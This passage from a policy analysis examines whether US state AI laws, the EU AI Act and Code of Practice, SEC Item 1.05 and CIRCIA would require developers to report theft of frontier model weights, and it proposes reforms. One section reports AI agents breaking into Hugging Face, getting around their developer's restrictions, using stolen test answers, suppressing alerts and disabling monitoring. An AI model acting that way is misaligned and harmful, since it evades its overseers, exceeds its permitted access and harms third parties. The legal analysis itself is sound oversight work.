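Even if a developer reports an incident, the public might learn very little. The report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. All three states exempt these reports from their public-records laws. California must produce yearly figures from January 2027, but they will be anonymized and must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity or trade secrets.

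### Other ways the state laws could bring a theft to light

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes how they protect unreleased weights. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. If a theft succeeded because the company had ignored its published security practices, the attorney general could fine it without showing that anyone was hurt, but would first have to learn of the theft.

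Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A company that knew its weights had been stolen could break this rule by telling the public that they never had been. The rule applies to statements, so a company that said nothing would probably not break it.

California's law gives some protection to employees who report concerns. This part of the law defines a critical safety incident more broadly, to include weight thefts that damage property. The definition determines which jobs qualify for protection, so the broader wording probably covers more security staff. To be protected, these employees must reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within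 the company. The provision does not mention journalists, who broke the news of OpenAI's 2023 breach.

The Illinois law may add an outside check. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and publish a redacted copy of the report. An auditor who examined how the company protects its weights might discover a theft. But the audit checks whether the developer has met its duties, so the auditor would not necessarily search for intruders or report any they found to the public.

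California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a confidentiality clause in a defence contract might override the law's reporting requirement and keep a theft secret.

### The New York bill that covered theft

New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would probably have covered the example. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required developers to report "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a frontier model's weights within 72 hours if the event provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but developers would have had to report the event even if no such harm had occurred.

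A developer could have argued that the theft of a weak or outdated model did not increase the risk enough to require disclosure. That would be hard to argue about an unreleased model that can break into company networks. The bill's sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, listed the theft of a dangerous model as an example of what developers would have to disclose, according to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*. He also listed unauthorized use of a model, which might have covered the reported access to Claude Mythos.

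Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and it aligned several of New York's definitions with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment kept the 72-hour deadline but removed the duty to report a theft before it caused harm. It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

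Hochul's quoted objection was to the whole bill, so it is not evidence that she opposed reporting thefts. The final law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also leaves a way to restore the duty, because the new office can consider further reporting requirements if it decides that they would help safety and transparency. A rule from the office could be quicker than a new law, though developers might argue that only the legislature can widen the definition of an incident.

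California's act contains no equivalent power. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology will review each year which models and developers the law should cover, but not which incidents they must report.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack

The first prominent test of these definitions was the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it under the state laws. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, which rules out the three kinds of incident that require harm and leaves only deception by the model.

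The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which might count as deceiving the developer. But they may have just been using every available means to complete the task, and in July there was no public evidence on whether they had tried to hide their actions. The law excludes deception in tests designed to provoke deception. The attack happened during a test of hacking ability that does not appear to have been designed for that purpose, so Arnold and Llerena think this condition was arguably met.

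The hardest condition to meet is a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents showed that they could attack a real company by themselves, but nearly every improvement in a model's abilities makes worse harm possible. An attack with limited losses is also far less harmful than one that kills 50 people. OpenAI's October report describes agents that suppressed alerts and turned off monitoring, which is closer to what the definition covers, but the company could still dispute the increase in risk.

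Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may need the results of an investigation to know whether it must report, even though reports are meant to start investigations. The problem is worse for weight theft, because the evidence of injury would be held by a victim with no connection to the developer.

### The European rules

The EU comes closest to requiring companies to report a theft. Its AI Act makes providers of the most advanced general-purpose models report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The act defines a serious incident by harms such as death, property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure, so a company could argue that a theft with no known victims does not qualify.

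The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted to help companies comply with the act, removes much of this doubt for companies that sign it. It counts copying a model's weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories have five days to report such a breach and two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

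The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) explains that signatories must describe the chain of events, the harm, the cause and their response. After the first report, they must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must also watch outside sources, such as news reports and research papers, for signs of incidents, which could help if a stolen copy turned up.

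The European Commission notes that the Code's safety chapter applies only to the small number of providers whose models the act classes as posing systemic risk. Signing the Code is optional, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

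The company in the example might still argue that it need not report the theft, because the act regulates models that companies place on the European market and the stolen model is unreleased. That argument would be weaker for a signatory that planned to sell the model in Europe than for one that planned to use it only internally. Any report would go to officials, who would not have to announce it.

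### The rule for listed companies

The SEC's Item 1.05 is the only rule in the table that would require a company to tell the general public about the theft itself. The company must file a public report within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, rather than within four business days of discovering the intruder. It must make that decision without unreasonable delay.

An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Damage to reputation and competitiveness counts, as well as immediate losses. A company that sells little besides its models would struggle to argue that the theft of its next one was immaterial, but a technology giant might find that easier. A $2 billion loss would be 10% of the value of a $20 billion developer but only 0.1% of the value of a $2 trillion one, even though the public could face the same danger in both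 cases.

A company might also decide that a theft by a spy service is immaterial because the spies will not compete for its customers. Its managers would have to be confident about who the thief was and what the thief would do, and investors might disagree if they learned of the theft.

A company can delay disclosure if the US attorney general finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days. The attorney general can extend it by another 30, and in extraordinary circumstances by a final 60 for national security reasons. The SEC would have to approve any delay beyond those 120 days. The filing need not include technical details that would hamper the company's response.

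The rule applies to companies with SEC reporting duties, such as the parent companies of Google and Facebook. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public and would take on these duties once its registration took effect. A developer that raises money only from private investors has no such duty. Public protection from a stolen model therefore depends partly on how its developer raises money, regardless of how dangerous the model is.

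### Personal data and critical infrastructure

Personal-data laws set strict deadlines. The GDPR's is 72 hours, compared with the SEC's four business days, according to Tech Jack Solutions. But in the example the intruder took no customer records, so these laws would normally not apply. A data protection authority could argue that a model contains personal data if it can repeat details about real people from its training material. Even if the authority were right, the report would cover those people's privacy rather than the danger of an attack.

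The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, or CIRCIA, could fit weight theft better. Congress passed it in 2022 to make companies in critical sectors report major hacks to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. A substantial loss of confidentiality can be enough to require a report, even if nobody is hurt. The act also protects reports from public-records requests and limits their use in lawsuits, which addresses some of the developer's reasons for keeping quiet.

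Companies don't have to report until CISA's final rule takes effect. In July 2026, the agency expected to finish it in September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reported on 4 September that the rule, still unfinished more than two years after CISA published its proposal, might be taking shape. The final wording matters for AI because it will determine which companies count as critical infrastructure. A developer the rule doesn't cover could still report voluntarily.

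A 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats with the government. It expired on 1 October 2025, and in November Congress revived it only until 30 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. A lawyer advising a company during an incident would want more reliable protection.

### What companies have promised

Of the voluntary commitments, the EU Code comes closest to a promise to report a theft, but the report would go to the AI Office, not to the public. Companies' own safety frameworks deal mainly with preventing theft. OpenAI's September 2026 rules for disclosing misbehaviour by its models do not cover theft by outsiders.

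A company could promise in its framework, for example, to tell a named authority within three days of confirming that somebody had copied its weights. California could then fine a large developer for breaking that promise, even though no law required the developer to make it. The risk of a fine makes a clear promise more believable, but it also gives companies a reason to write vague ones. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30days, but removing the promise after a theft would probably attract questions.

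The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has had an agreement since 2025 for sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A developer could use it to warn competitors that an intruder had got in through software they all use. Hospitals and banks are not members, so they would not receive the warning through this agreement. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so it adds no legal duty to report a theft.

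Politicians can also request information about thefts. In autumn 2026, Representative Ro Khanna of California asked for data on attempted thefts of model weights. Even rough totals would be useful, because nobody outside the industry knows how many attempts developers detect. Nobody has to answer a letter from one member of Congress, but a congressional committee can issue a subpoena.

### Proposals to report a theft before it causes harm

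Arnold and Llerena want the law to cover model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. They argue that the government would learn little new from a law limited to mass casualties. More broadly, they would require reports of events that reveal something unexpected, show advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or expose security failures. Regulators could adjust the list as they learned which events mattered.

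Such a law would have to settle how certain a developer must be before it reports. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This standard might excuse a developer from reporting weight theft if its logs were too poor to show what an intruder copied. The law could instead require a report whenever an intruder reached the weights, unless the developer could show that nobody copied them. That would give developers a reason to keep good records.

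It would also produce false alarms. If intruders reached weights ten times a year across the industry and copied them twice, up to eight of the ten reports could be false alarms, but one agency could easily investigate all ten. A rule that covered every unauthorized attempt to open a file would be much worse, since the agency might miss the serious cases among reports of careless employees and mistyped commands.

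Reports also need to include more detail. After the Hugging Face attack, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that a date and a short summary would not answer, including how long the developer took to detect the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and whether any harm was ongoing. If a model were stolen, officials would also need to know what it can do and how the intruder got in. Since a developer can't predict every question officials will have, Arnold and Llerena would give agencies the power to investigate.

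Critics can fairly object that stricter reporting would burden companies. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where a full report would distract staff from containing an incident, the company could send a brief notice and provide the rest afterwards. Less urgent incidents could go into periodic reports. A weight theft should probably be reported sooner, because the thief's lead may be short. A brief notice takes a few hours to write, so the burden is a stronger objection to requiring reports of many kinds of minor incidents than to requiring reports of weight theft.

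Leaks are a more serious concern. A file describing how somebody broke into a frontier developer would interest other hackers, and government agencies get hacked too. If a developer had to report to five authorities, each with an independent 5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 23%. Sending the first notice to one well-protected federal agency would reduce this risk. All three state laws let developers meet their reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard if the state approves one, though the New York State Senate still requires a copy of each report.

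The initial notice could also leave out the weakness the intruder used, and investigators could learn about it in person. Arnold and Llerena say any reporting law needs clear rules on confidentiality, and suggest combining reports anonymously in some cases. Anonymity would work poorly for a theft, because so few companies have frontier models and officials would need to know whose model was stolen to do anything useful.

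The legal risk of reporting a theft is harder to remove. An exemption from public-records laws does not by itself stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its own records in a lawsuit. In Illinois the report goes to the attorney general, the same official who can sue the developer. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that this was part of the act as passed. A developer that admits a theft could give its opponent in court evidence that it broke its own security framework.

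Lawmakers could forbid using a promptly filed report as evidence, as CIRCIA largely does, while leaving the developer liable for the security failure. Prosecutors would have to prove the failure with logs or witnesses. This seems a better compromise than waiving the penalty for careless security, provided that lawmakers also raise the penalty for concealment. A $1 million fine is far less than the $40 million that the developer in the earlier example would save by staying silent.

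### What a government could do with a report

The state offices that receive reports under the AI laws could probably do little with a report on their own. California's Office of Emergency Services has to review each report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but it does not have to warn anyone. Arnold and Llerena argue that states often lack the resources and expertise to handle national security matters, and that information is much less useful if it stays "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

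Federal agencies could try to identify the thief. The developer might have an internet address or malware that it did not recognize, and an intelligence service might connect it to a group it was already watching. The FBI could ask other companies for records and try to seize any computers the thief had rented in the United States or a friendly country. An early report could also lead other victims to save logs they would otherwise have deleted.

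A government could also find out how dangerous the stolen model is. The UK's AI Security Institute or an American equivalent could test the developer's original copy with its safeguards removed. If the model were especially good at finding flaws in a certain kind of software, CISA could ask the makers of that software to look first at the parts where the model found flaws. At the same time, it could privately warn power companies and hospital networks, with instructions that do not reveal the theft.

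Allies could help, because the thief or the victims may be outside the developer's country. The EU's AI Office might hear of a theft at an American company before the US government did, if the company had signed the Code and had no duty to report at home. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act lets European authorities share confidential information with countries that have suitable agreements, and they recommend setting these up in advance. If negotiations began only after a theft, the stolen model might no longer be ahead of other models by the time they finished.

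If officials knew a foreign state was responsible, they could respond with sanctions, criminal charges or a private demand that it stop. None of these would bring the weights back, and a public accusation might reveal how the government identified the thief. Accusing the state might still be worthwhile if it made that state more cautious about using the model or stealing the next one.

A duty to report to the government does not guarantee that the people at risk will be warned, because the government may have its own reasons for silence, as the NSA did with its hacking tools. An intelligence agency might want to keep watching the thief, and officials might fear embarrassment if they had assured the public that the developer was secure.

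The SEC's delay rule could be a model for dealing with this. A law could require the government to announce every confirmed theft of a frontier model after a fixed period, such as 60 days, unless a senior official certified in writing that an announcement would do more harm than good. The certificate would expire after another 30 or 60 days, and an official would then have to justify secrecy again. A congressional committee could see each certificate in confidence. The public might still wait months, but an official would have to take responsibility for each extension, which no one has to do now.
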